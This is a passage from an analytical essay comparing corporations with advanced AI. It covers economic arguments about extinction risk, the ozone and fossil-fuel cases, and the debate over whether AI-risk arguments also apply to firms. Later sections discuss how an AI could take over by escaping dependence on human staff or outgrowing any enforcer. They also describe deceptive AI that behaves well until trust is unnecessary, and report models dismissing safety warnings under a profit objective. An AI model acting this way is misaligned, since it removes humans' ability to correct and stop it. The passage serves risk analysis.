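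*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal for putting AI agents inside a new kind of company, relies instead on voters, who it says will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue but matter less, with politicians taking AI's advice on which laws to pass and how to word them. Elections also bind governments partly because officials and soldiers will not obey a government that ignores the result.

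Perhaps everyone could have an AI that represented their interests. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* compares this to giving sincere human advocates to a troop of monkeys whose valuable forest lies beside a growing city. The advocates can see what other people are doing to the forest, but that doesn't give them the power to stop it. The analogy assumes that people who don't care about monkeys already hold most of the city's power, and Davidson disputes that assumption.

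### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show people losing power with little resistance, but new technology has often provoked organised opposition. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. He also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union regulates AI more tightly than the United States, and China's Communist Party has its own means of control.

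The machine-breakers lost, as Jedlička largely concedes. Their descendants did better through unions and the vote, but at a time when factories and armies still needed them. The screenwriters could bargain because studios still needed scripts. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes become useless once AI can do the strikers' jobs, so resistance has to succeed before then.

Countries that restrain automation might also fall behind those that don't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents this as an unsolved prisoner's dilemma, in which any nation that breaks an agreement captures the markets of those that keep it. Davidson is more hopeful, because only a few countries and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and trustworthy AI could help them reach agreements. The boat companies show why repetition helps, since a company that cheats one year can expect to be punished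 the next. But rivals would have no later chance to punish a country if one year's cheating gave it an irreversible lead.

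## Whether profit-seeking could cause existential catastrophe

Even the worst disasters described so far left survivors who could recover; China's population was growing again by 1962. An existential catastrophe would allow no recovery. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, explains the difference in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Economists often judge a policy by adding up the well-being it produces each year. Leigh multiplies each year's figure by a survival term, which is 1 while humanity exists and 0 afterwards, so the years after extinction add nothing to the total.

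A business could contribute to an existential catastrophe in several ways. A company might cause one by letting an engineered virus escape from its laboratory. A drug company might fail to prevent one by shelving a vaccine because few people would pay for it. A company that sold synthetic DNA without checking its customers would make one more likely, although somebody else would have to misuse the product. Researchers have already assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they ordered for about $100,000. No owner would profit from his own extinction, so the case against profit-seeking is mainly that businesses neglect protection and add risk.

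Venkatesh (2025) makes that case in detail in *Capitalism and the Very Long Term*. He defines capitalism as a system in which private owners, competing in markets, make most of the decisions about production. Since an economy can be more or less capitalistic, he draws both a weak and a strong conclusion. The weak one is that concern for the long term favours less capitalism, for example through taxes, regulation and public investment. The strong one is that it favours a different system, in which private owners no longer make most of those decisions. He is more confident of the weak conclusion.

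Venkatesh's argument starts from the number of people who may live in the future, which he cites as at least 10^14 by one estimate, about ten thousand times the number alive today. He needs to assume only that their interests count for something when people choose an economic system, not that they outweigh everyone else's.

### Buyers who have not been born

Someone born in 2500 can't pay a firm today to leave the climate alone, so the firm's effects on her are an externality. Venkatesh considers a reply based on an example from the philosopher John Broome. A forester is deciding whether to plant oaks or redwoods, which nobody will fell for centuries. She plans to sell the forest in her lifetime, so she cares what the next owner will pay. That owner will care what the following one will pay, and so on until someone sells the timber to people who want it. So the wishes of future buyers can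 affect what she plants.

The chain depends on each owner's expectations, which may be wrong. Venkatesh's main objection is that a revolution, an invasion or a change in what people think anyone should own may also break the chain. If it had a 1 per cent chance of breaking each year, it would have about a 5 per cent chance of lasting three centuries and a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. The forester would therefore give distant buyers much less weight than present ones, even if she knew exactly what they would want.

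Broome's example works for timber over a few decades, but not for a stable climate, because nobody can restrict access to it and sell it. The economist Tyler Cowen, who defends markets on behalf of the distant future, accepts that future generations can't make contracts today. In *Caring about the Distant Future* (2007), he imagines a trust that borrows against future generations' income and bids for policies they would like. He thinks present decisions would then favour them more.

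### Survival as a public good

Preventing extinction is a public good. Everyone benefits whether or not they pay, and protecting one person doesn't leave less protection for others. Markets supply too little of such goods, even when the people who would benefit are alive and able to pay.

Suppose a company could reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million by spending $1 billion. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average. If each life is worth $1 million, the protection is worth $8 billion. But if the company has a million shareholders, the protection saves only one of their lives on average, so it is worth $1 million to them. The company could try to charge everyone else, but each person would be just as safe if they let the others pay.

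Suppose the same company has a product that would earn $1 billion and add one in a million to the chance of extinction. The expected loss from the added danger is $8 billion for the world but only $1 million for the shareholders, so they gain by selling it. A court could take the judgment-proof chemical plant's $100 million after an accident, but no court would exist to collect damages from this company if its product caused human extinction.

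These calculations leave out future people. The Australian Treasury lecture reports similar results from the economist Charles Jones, who asked how much to spend on reducing the extinction risk from AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1 per cent of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. His main estimate for people who care only about themselves is over 8 per cent. These figures depend heavily on guesses about how large the danger is and how far spending would reduce it.

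Governments have a similar problem, because survival is a public good for the whole world. A country of 300 million people that counted only its own citizens would value the company's $1 billion protection at $300 million, so it would also refuse to pay for it. Leigh adds that politicians get little credit for preventing a pandemic. Unlike a company, a state can tax its citizens to pay for protection, but countries still need to agree to share the cost.

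### Investors who discount too steeply

Venkatesh's next premise is that investors undervalue distant gains, even those they would receive themselves. This is why an owner might kill all his whales. Over thirty years, long-term American government debt has paid an average of 1.7 per cent a year above inflation. An investor who discounts at that rate would rather have $20 now than $100 in a century, or $400 million in a thousand years. At 0.1 per cent a year, $20 now would be equivalent to only about $54 in a thousand years.

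Some discounting of future benefits is sensible, because society may not survive to enjoy them. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change accounted for this with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of catastrophe. But investors also face dangers that society doesn't. Suppose there is another 0.5 per cent chance each year that a government seizes their property or that the financial system collapses but society survives. A planner who discounted only for the risk to society would then give a benefit 500 years away 61 per cent of the weight it would have today, and an investor would give it 5 per cent. Managers have even shorter horizons, since they may retire or lose their jobs before an investment pays off.

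The comparison between 1.7 and 0.1 per cent is misleading, however. Venkatesh says that he is concerned with well-being, but the interest rate is a return on money. If people are growing richer, an extra dollar will do less for them later than it would now. Cowen gives the usual formula, in which the discount rate on money is

pure time preference + (rate at which extra money loses value × growth rate)

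Suppose incomes grow by 1.5 per cent a year and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. A planner who discounted future well-being only for the 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe would still discount money at 1.6 per cent. Investors might then be nearly right about roads or timber, at least while growth continues. But this is no reason to count a richer person's death as a smaller loss, so Venkatesh's objection is much stronger when survival is at stake.

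Cowen also rejects discounting well-being merely because it is far in the future, and repeated the point in Cato Unbound (2019). But he doubts that governments would do better than investors, because politicians often look no further than the next election. A landowner who cares nothing for future generations may still keep his trees standing to preserve the value of his land. However, an investor who looks thirty years ahead has little reason to prevent a catastrophe two hundred years away, even if ministers look less far ahead than he does.

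### Whether growth makes up for the neglect

Cowen's main argument for markets is that small differences in growth compound into enormous differences in wealth. If the United States had grown by one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. After about 110 years, an extra percentage point of annual growth makes a country three times as rich as it would otherwise have been. Cowen therefore wants governments to maximise sustainable growth. He counts leisure and the environment as part of output, and thinks the evidence favours private property, the rule of law and market institutions.

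Venkatesh first replies that capitalism may not deserve all the credit, because the past three centuries also brought scientific discoveries, fossil fuels, colonisation, democracy and the potato. This point is fair for history in general but less convincing for North and South Korea, which began with a common culture and ended up with very different incomes. He acknowledges that comparison as evidence for capitalism, although the two countries also differed in other ways.

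He also argues that even if capitalism produced the most growth in the past, another system might do so in future. That is possible, but its being possible is no reason to expect it. His point about limits to growth is better. If the economy grew by 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow or stop long before then.

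Cowen's calculation needs only a century or two, so a limit on growth thousands of years away doesn't refute it. But such a limit does change what matters most over the very long term. Suppose humanity will eventually reach some maximum standard of living and keep it for a million years. Faster growth might bring that standard forward by a century, but adding 1 percentage point to the chance of extinction would take away, on average, ten thousand years of life at that standard. Cowen writes in *Caring about the distant future* that growth is worth little without a long future in which to enjoy it, and gives the example of a world about to end.

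Finally, Venkatesh replies that more growth may not increase well-being. Growth has paid for medicine and schooling, but it has also brought factory farming, and extra income benefits people less as they become richer. Growth also brought nuclear weapons and new ways to engineer diseases. If it continues to increase such dangers, faster growth could leave future people worse off on average.

### Wealth that pays for protection

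Economic growth can also reduce the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start with a model in which each level of technology carries some yearly chance of catastrophe, called the hazard rate. If X is the total of these rates over all future time, the chance that humanity never has such a catastrophe is

e^(−X)

Suppose humanity faces a 0.2 per cent annual risk of existential catastrophe for a century, until technology makes it safe. The total hazard, X, is then 0.2, and the chance of survival is 82 per cent. If all technology advances twice as fast, the dangerous period lasts fifty years and the chance of survival rises to 90 per cent. If progress stops halfway, the hazard never goes away, so catastrophe is eventually certain.

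This works only if later technology really is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect safety is that richer people will give up more consumption for it. In their second model, a planner chooses a share x of possible output to consume, and the rest goes on safety. If A is the level of technology, the hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β

where β is greater than both α and 1. For example, let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if society keeps its old level of consumption and gives up all the extra, x halves and so does the hazard. Society could instead cut x by about 30 per cent, which would allow 40 per cent more consumption with no more danger than before. As people become richer, they value another increase in consumption less and have more to lose, so a sensible planner spends more on safety. If this effect is strong enough,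 the hazard rises at first and later falls towards zero.

According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), such models fit the evidence that societies put more weight on safety as they become richer. *Summary*, an account of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, objects that consumption drives the danger in Aschenbrenner's earlier version, whereas the most worrying risks plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 model partly answers this objection by letting technology raise the hazard directly. But it still assumes that enough spending on safety can overcome the added danger, which is hard to know for weapons nobody has invented.

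It also assumes a planner who weighs the danger to everyone. The company that wouldn't spend $1 billion on protection had no such planner, and making its shareholders ten times richer would not have solved the problem. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can increase the danger if policy fails badly enough. If dangerous technology accelerates while protective measures arrive no sooner, the chance of survival can drop to zero. A later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high. Stopping growth is therefore a poor remedy, but people still need to make sure that some of the wealth is spent on protection.

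*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Growiec and Prettner, models a world run by advanced AI that takes no steps against existential risk. In that world, faster growth raises the chance of extinction.

All this gives good support to Venkatesh's weak conclusion. A carbon tax, public money for vaccines or an enforceable limit on dangerous research would make an economy less capitalistic in his sense. The conclusion is modest, since many economists who like capitalism would favour such measures, and Cowen could accept any that made growth more sustainable.

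### Owners who resist correction

To reach his strong conclusion, Venkatesh has to show that capitalism would prevent these corrections. He argues that wealthy owners tend to oppose taxes and regulation more than the average voter does, and have more ways to get what they want. They can lobby, fund campaigns, own newspapers or withhold investment. Governments have passed laws against owners' wishes, such as bans on child labour, but usually under pressure from people who stood to gain, and people in the distant future can't strike, march or vote to apply that pressure.

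Some rich people give money to reduce existential risk. Venkatesh doubts that they are reliable, and points to Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent donor who was convicted of fraud. His stronger argument, which resembles Alexander's, is that scruples are a disadvantage in competition. Chuck Prince of Citigroup at first kept the bank away from risky mortgage investments, but its profits fell behind its rivals', and in 2005 he began expanding that business. If he had refused, the board might have replaced him with someone who agreed.

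Owners do not always succeed in resisting correction. Two long disputes over atmospheric pollution show that their success depends heavily on what they stand to lose.

#### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if they proved to threaten health. It then led the industry's opposition to further controls, according to Smith (1998). In a 1986 statement, DuPont said it had expected any damage to be gradual, leaving time for research before governments made new rules.

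From 1986 DuPont lobbied for an international treaty to restrict CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, find commercial reasons for this change in position. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont had promising alternatives that could earn more if governments restricted CFCs. Scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont also faced the threat of new American rules, and a treaty would apply to its foreign competitors too.

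DuPont still didn't want to give up CFCs completely. On 4 March 1988, six months after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to American senators that the evidence didn't justify dramatic cuts. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by Greenpeace, quotes the letter as proof that the company was still fighting effective controls. Less than two weeks later, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was also thinning over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. Later that month, DuPont announced that it would phase out the most damaging CFCs, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*.

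Commercial motives explain DuPont's support for a treaty better than they explain this last step, since its markets had hardly changed in three weeks. Its leading substitute, 134a, still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. But DuPont could afford to give up its CFC sales, which at $600 million a year were only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

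Falkner (2005) stresses how much the Montreal Protocol changed after 1987. Governments first agreed to halve CFC production, then in 1990 to end it by 2000, and in 1992 to end it in rich countries by 1996. They restricted trade with countries that had not joined and paid poorer countries to switch. Scientists now expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040. One CFC substitute, HFC-134a, is a powerful greenhouse gas, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut back such substitutes.

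#### Fossil fuels

Exxon's scientists studied the greenhouse effect from the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compares forecasts that the company's scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Between 63 and 83 per cent of the forecasts proved accurate, depending on the method of comparison. The average forecast was 0.2 °C of warming per decade, close to what happened. In public, the company emphasised doubt. In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, dismissed such forecasts as based on unproven models or speculation.

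The Global Carbon Project estimated that fossil fuels and cement released a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about two-thirds more than in 1990. In January 2026 the United States left the Paris climate agreement for the second time. Solar panels and batteries have become much cheaper, and emissions have fallen in dozens of countries. But the United Nations Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that existing policies would still lead to about 2.8 °C of warming by the end of the century.

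| | CFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Importance to the company | About 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue | Nearly all of Exxon's business |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | Thousands of companies and many governments |
| Substitutes | Largely sold by the same companies | Largely sold by competitors |
| International rules | Binding limits and trade restrictions | National targets without penalties |

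DuPont could make money from the solution, while Exxon would have had to give up most of its business. That supports Venkatesh's claim about resistance, but only where owners have a lot to lose. Other people resisted too. In 2018 the French government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax after mass protests by people, many of whom couldn't easily do without a car. The ozone treaty protected living voters from skin cancer, so it is weak evidence that people would make similar sacrifices for someone born in a thousand years.

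Neither form of pollution is a clear example of a company nearly ending humanity. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in a thousand from climate change and one in six from all causes, mostly AI and engineered diseases. These are informed guesses. By his estimates, the fossil fuel industry has caused great harm that humanity would probably survive. It has also made an existential catastrophe slightly more likely, perhaps partly by increasing the chance of hunger and war.

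### Whether another system would do better

Venkatesh's strong conclusion also depends on there being an alternative that would protect the future better. He doesn't design one, but he offers reasons for hope. Governments and volunteers already provide public goods, from schools to Wikipedia, and states often fund research that would pay off too slowly for private investors. Voters can support a policy because it is right, whereas a firm that gives up too much profit may go out of business.

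The record of planned economies is strong evidence that abolishing private ownership would not be enough to prevent existential catastrophe, since a state without capitalists can also cause or increase the danger. The Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal and secretly ran a vast biological weapons programme for years after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. Both were responses to military rivalry, and profit played little part.

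Venkatesh could reply that he wants more democracy, not Soviet planning. His definition of capitalism also excludes some forms of market socialism, in which workers own the firms and compete for customers. But extinction prevention would still be a public good under worker ownership. A cooperative that spent more on safety than its rivals would still be at a competitive disadvantage, and workers who owned an oil company could lose their jobs as well as their profits.

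Norway gives some idea of what democratic ownership can achieve. The state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, and Norway has taxed carbon emissions since 1991. It has saved much of its oil income in a fund for future generations, now worth about $2 trillion. Elected governments have therefore planned much further ahead with the money than most private owners would. But they have kept approving new oil and gas fields, whose emissions mostly harm people who will never share in the fund.

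## Corporations compared with advanced AI optimisers

Corporations have existed for centuries without destroying humanity. Whether their record is a guide to AI depends on how closely a corporation resembles an advanced AI optimiser, meaning a present or hypothetical AI system that plans towards a goal better than people can. Both can have goals that leave out something people value. But a bad goal does little damage if the system pursuing it is weak, so the comparison depends heavily on what each can do.

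### What many minds can do together

Bostrom describes three ways to be superintelligent: thinking much faster than people, combining many minds, and having better thoughts. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers, argues that corporations come close to superintelligence only by combining many minds. A company can design every part of a smartphone because its staff can divide the work into pieces that are each small enough for one person. Arbital observes that Boeing's best airliner is probably far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone.

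In his video on the analogy, Robert Miles points out that specialisation gives a company more knowledge than any individual could have, since one engineer understands engines and another understands aerodynamics. Its knowledge of engines, however, is no better than that of its engine specialists. A single AI model already has this kind of breadth, since it can write software, translate Turkish and explain tax law.

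Strategy and invention are harder to divide among people. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010, before computers could beat the best players. The company would probably not have played much better than its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat "the World", a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

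Miles built a simple model of how much a team can gain by collecting ideas. Suppose the quality of people's ideas averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. Each member of a team suggests one idea, and the team keeps the best. If the ideas are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected quality of the best of n ideas is

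100 + 20 × c(n)

where c(n) is the expected largest value among n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| People | c(n) | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 111 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 131 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 165 |
| 8 billion | 6.42 | 228 |

Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points, and the next nine hundred people add only 15. Miles gives lower figures in the video, such as 107 for two people and about 135 for a thousand. Those would fit a standard deviation of 10 to 12, and they show the same diminishing gains.

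If a single AI system's average idea were as good as the thousand people's best, with the same spread, the best of a thousand ideas from that system would score about 230, slightly more than the best idea of everyone alive. The exact numbers are unreliable, because real ideas are unlikely to follow the bell curve so far from the average. But in this model, improving the quality of each idea raises the best score far more than adding people does.

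Miles thinks the model overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and because somebody has to recognise the best one. If managers' errors of judgement are as large as the spread in the quality of the ideas, the idea they choose from a thousand will average only 146, which is worse than a hundred people would achieve with a perfect judge. In 2016 the program AlphaGo made a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that a commentator took for a mistake but that turned out to be pretty much the winning move. Miles argues that a company playing Go would never have chosen that move, even if an employee had suggested it.

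Arbital points out that nobody knows how to combine people's strategic judgement to match that of a greater mind. It may still be possible in principle, and one commenter on AISafety.info's article saw no reason why a sufficiently clever arrangement of human minds could not imitate a greater one.

### Ideas that nobody can follow

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Generations of mathematicians, in Miles's terms a very large team, had looked for a proof. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A person and an AI system therefore found an idea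 that the whole profession had missed, though the case doesn't show what Claude would have found without Alpöge.

It also changes Miles's point about recognising good ideas. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Nobody has a version that people can read. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop".

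Mathematicians can accept an idea they cannot follow if a program has checked the proof. Anthropic expects machine checking to reduce the work of evaluating new proofs, which can take years. Most business decisions cannot be checked this way. No program can confirm that a plan to enter the Brazilian market will work, so if an AI proposed a brilliant plan that a company's managers could not understand, they would have to reject it or trust it.

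### Speed, copying and self-improvement

How much faster a company is than one person depends on the task. Ten people can add up a thousand numbers almost ten times as fast as one person, but they can't speed up a simulation in which every second depends on the one before. Miles explains this with two terms from computer networking, throughput (how much work a system finishes in a given time) and latency (how long it takes to finish one piece). Companies have high throughput, but they can't react faster than the people in them, and they usually react more slowly. Miles considers this limit on reaction speed a big part of why governments can control companies.

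AI systems can be much faster than corporations. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) estimated that people would need 132,800 hours to translate the paper into Lean. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify the proof in Lean. Some of this advantage may come from running many copies of a model at once. But to finish as quickly, a company would have needed about 7,800 experts working without breaks or wasted effort. Cook's estimate is rough, since he guessed how much harder a research paper is to translate than a textbook. If it were ten times too high, the company would still have needed 780 experts.

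AI models are also easier to copy than employees. A company that grows from 1,000 people to 2,000 has to find and train the new employees, and the number of pairs who might need to talk rises from about 500,000 to 2 million. An AI developer with enough computers can start a thousand more copies of a model in minutes, and each copy begins with everything the model learned in training.

However, copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that, in Miles's model, three-quarters of the variation in quality comes from how well a problem suits the AI, which affects every copy equally. The best idea from a thousand copies would then score about 132, compared with 165 for a thousand independent thinkers. Copying an AI is therefore more useful for getting through a lot of work than for finding an unusually good idea.

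Corporations are also poor at increasing their own intelligence. Arbital notes that very few use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Managers may dislike them because the results are often embarrassing. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is more generous, noting that organisations already try to improve how they think by hiring analysts and buying software. But better software does not change the analysts' brains, whereas an AI system that improved its own design would be more capable when it made the next round of improvements.

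AI systems are improving quickly, although people still direct much of the work. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a related result. Three months later, Claude and Alpöge had proved it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. The proof is good evidence of Claude's mathematical ability, but it doesn't establish how far or how fast AI would improve by making better AI.

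### Unity, and staff who would refuse

According to Arbital, a paperclip maximiser would run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. People in a company have careers, friends and rivals to think about, and even an airline intent on raising revenue can have departments that feed its pricing system biased figures. But copies of a model cooperate perfectly only if they pursue the same outcome whoever instructs them, and they don't automatically do so. If two companies use Claude to negotiate with each other, one copy will try to raise the price and the other to lower it.

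People inside a company can also refuse to carry out its plans. Arbital mentions tobacco companies, which have done great harm but consist of humans who would object to being turned into paperclips. Managers also face personal penalties. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might gain, but the people who arranged it would risk prison and receive only part of the benefit. A board might conceivably persuade itself to make a decision that would kill everyone, including the directors, but it would have to overcome the personal interests of nearly everybody involved.

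This safeguard works much better against a plan that would kill the staff than against slow harm or harm to strangers. DuPont's scientists and lawyers knew a good deal about PFOA, and some of them wanted to stop using it, but production went on. The Soviet scientists who opposed the whaling programme also failed to stop it.

An AI system has no life outside work to protect, and a firm that replaced its staff with AI could lose the people who might have refused an order. Today's models can refuse too, but their judgement depends on their instructions. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) found that one sentence making profit the main objective led models to dismiss more safety warnings in borderline cases.

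### Whether the case for AI risk proves too much

If corporations have their own goals and are more capable than any one person, an argument that systems with these traits will destroy humanity should apply to them too. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, tested the usual argument for existential risk from AI by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations" in its premises.

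| | Advanced AI | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Having goals | People will build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful | People build companies that pursue goals, for the same reason |
| Having bad goals | Good goals are hard to specify, and a goal such as raising revenue can work for a while before it does terrible harm | Good goals are just as hard to specify, and many companies already try to raise revenue |
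| Having power | AI systems more capable than people could take control of the future, suddenly or by gathering resources | Companies more capable than any one person could do the same |
| Conclusion | The future will probably be very bad | The future will probably be very bad |

Few people believe the conclusion about corporations. Grace agrees that the argument identifies real problems with them, but people and other organisations have kept those problems more or less under control. She infers that the argument leaves something out. In the same essay, she still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she doesn't see how anyone could be nearly certain of disaster.

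Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who work on AI safety, replied later that year. They argued that corporations have no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. A company contains only a small fraction of the world's people. Walmart, one of the largest private employers, has about 2.1 million staff, or roughly one in 4,000 people worldwide. A company could still be dangerous if its staff worked together extremely well, but in practice they only partly share its goals, and coordinating them takes a lot of effort. Jenner and Treutlein thought competition between firms could eventually lead to very bad outcomes, but much more slowly than AI is gaining abilities.

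Grace anticipated this kind of reply. She wrote that if people say corporations are made of humans who can restrain them, or aren't intelligent or coherent enough to take over, then the original argument should state these conditions, so that it applies to AI and not to corporations. She is right, and the argument therefore needs AI that is more capable than everyone who might try to stop it. Assuming only that AI will be more capable than a person is not enough, because Boeing is already more capable than a person at designing aircraft.

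Jenner and Treutlein's revised argument was roughly that people would keep building stronger AI systems until one could overpower humanity, because people want to achieve difficult things and rivals make those things harder. For example, an AI that places political adverts might be enough to win an election until the other party gets one too, and each party would then want a better system. They didn't claim that an AI slightly more capable than a person could take over the world.

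AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's essay, still included her objection in a later list. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* calls for an explanation of why corporations are not an existential risk if competent agents with bad goals are. It also suggests that people could protect themselves from AI as they do from companies, by checking which systems deserve trust and making them compete for users. Checking would be harder than with a roofer, whose customer eventually discovers the leak, because a deceptive AI system might behave well until it no longer needed anyone's trust.

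### Whether AI would maximise as imperfectly as firms do

Grace also questioned whether AI systems would pursue their goals as relentlessly as the argument assumes. She calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to reach it. A thermostat that also controls the windows is slightly closer to a maximiser than an ordinary one, and an extreme version might build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Few customers would choose that version over one that gets them most of what they want without dreadful side effects. Employers may likewise prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who will do anything for the company.

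In the future Grace imagines, an AI might try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It would study the market and plan ahead, but it wouldn't develop technology to control shoppers' brains. The retail chains that charged nearly the same price in all their stores were pseudo-agents in this sense. She adds that customers would still accept AI systems that are more relentless than society would want, because some of the side effects would fall on other people.

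Jenner and Treutlein thought this would hold only for fairly easy tasks, such as driving a car across town. An AI that reliably does something nobody has ever done must find a new way to do it, and they worried that most new ways would involve gathering resources or manipulating people. The Riemann proof partly supports them. It achieved a very difficult goal by a new method that human readers couldn't understand, but as far as anyone knows it didn't require deceiving or harming anybody. The danger depends on what the method involves as well as on how hard the goal is. Proving a theorem mostly takes computers and electricity, whereas ending a war or cornering a market means changing what other people do.

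### Governments as a better comparison

Corporations may also be the wrong organisations to compare with the most powerful AI. Another reply to Grace argued that the greatest danger should come from the strongest organisations, and the American and Chinese governments are much stronger than any company. Governments have built nuclear arsenals and have come close to using them several times. Some have seized enormous power over their own people. So far, no government has ruled the whole world or lasted for ever, but technology could change this.

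The reply illustrates the point with a sister Earth where no organisation is larger than a family, and whose inhabitants ask us whether forming bigger ones would be safe. Telling them only about companies and leaving out states would mislead them. So would treating companies' good behaviour as a fact about companies alone, since governments don't let them own nuclear weapons. If companies had been the strongest organisations on Earth, some might have built arsenals too.

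History offers less reassurance than people draw from it, because human organisations did create a means of killing a large part of humanity once they had the technology. About 12,000 nuclear warheads still exist. But the arsenals are not a close match for the paperclip maximiser, because neither superpower wanted a nuclear war. The danger came from rivalry, fear and faulty equipment. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system signalled that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false and told his superiors so.

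### The difference that matters most

The most important difference is whether anyone else can still stop the system. If an AI had a terrible goal, no human staff and perfectly loyal copies, but no more power than a medium-sized bank, police and courts could deal with it roughly as they deal with a fraudulent bank. The East India Company had ordinary human staff but far more power than the villagers it ruled in Bengal, and the humanity of its officials did little to protect them.

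However, the East India Company was subject to Parliament, and most of its soldiers were Indian. Many of those soldiers rebelled in 1857. The British defeated them, but the government took over the Company's territories the next year. Although depending on people did not make the Company kind, it meant that others could eventually take its power away.

The number of people in an organisation is therefore a weaker limit than Jenner and Treutlein suggest. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers, though he soon had thousands of local allies. An organisation is limited more by its dependence on people who may refuse to cooperate. Speed, copying and self-improvement are dangerous mainly because they could free an AI from that dependence, or let it act before anyone could respond.

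*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a contract restrains an agent only if a third party can enforce it, and that an AI might be too strong for anybody to do that. This would undermine earlier work, which treats misaligned AI as a principal–agent problem that better contracts could reduce. Everything that restrains DuPont or Meta, including fines, takeovers and prison, also relies on an enforcer stronger than the company.

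It is uncertain whether AI will reach that point. One reader told Jenner and Treutlein that the strength needed to take over rises as everyone else gets stronger. A modern soldier has far more destructive power than an ancient one, but still can't conquer the world alone, because everyone else's weapons improved too. Similarly, people could get better at controlling AI and use some AI systems to watch others. Jenner and Treutlein conceded that their reply had not dealt with this well, but they expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to handle it. Grace had made a related argument that a feedback loop of self-improvement doesn't show that AI will advance fast enough to cause disaster, since technology has long helped people improve technology.

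AI systems in 2026 are much faster than companies at some tasks and have contributed to ideas that the best human specialists missed. But they still run in data centres that people own, power and repair.

### Illustration, warning and prediction

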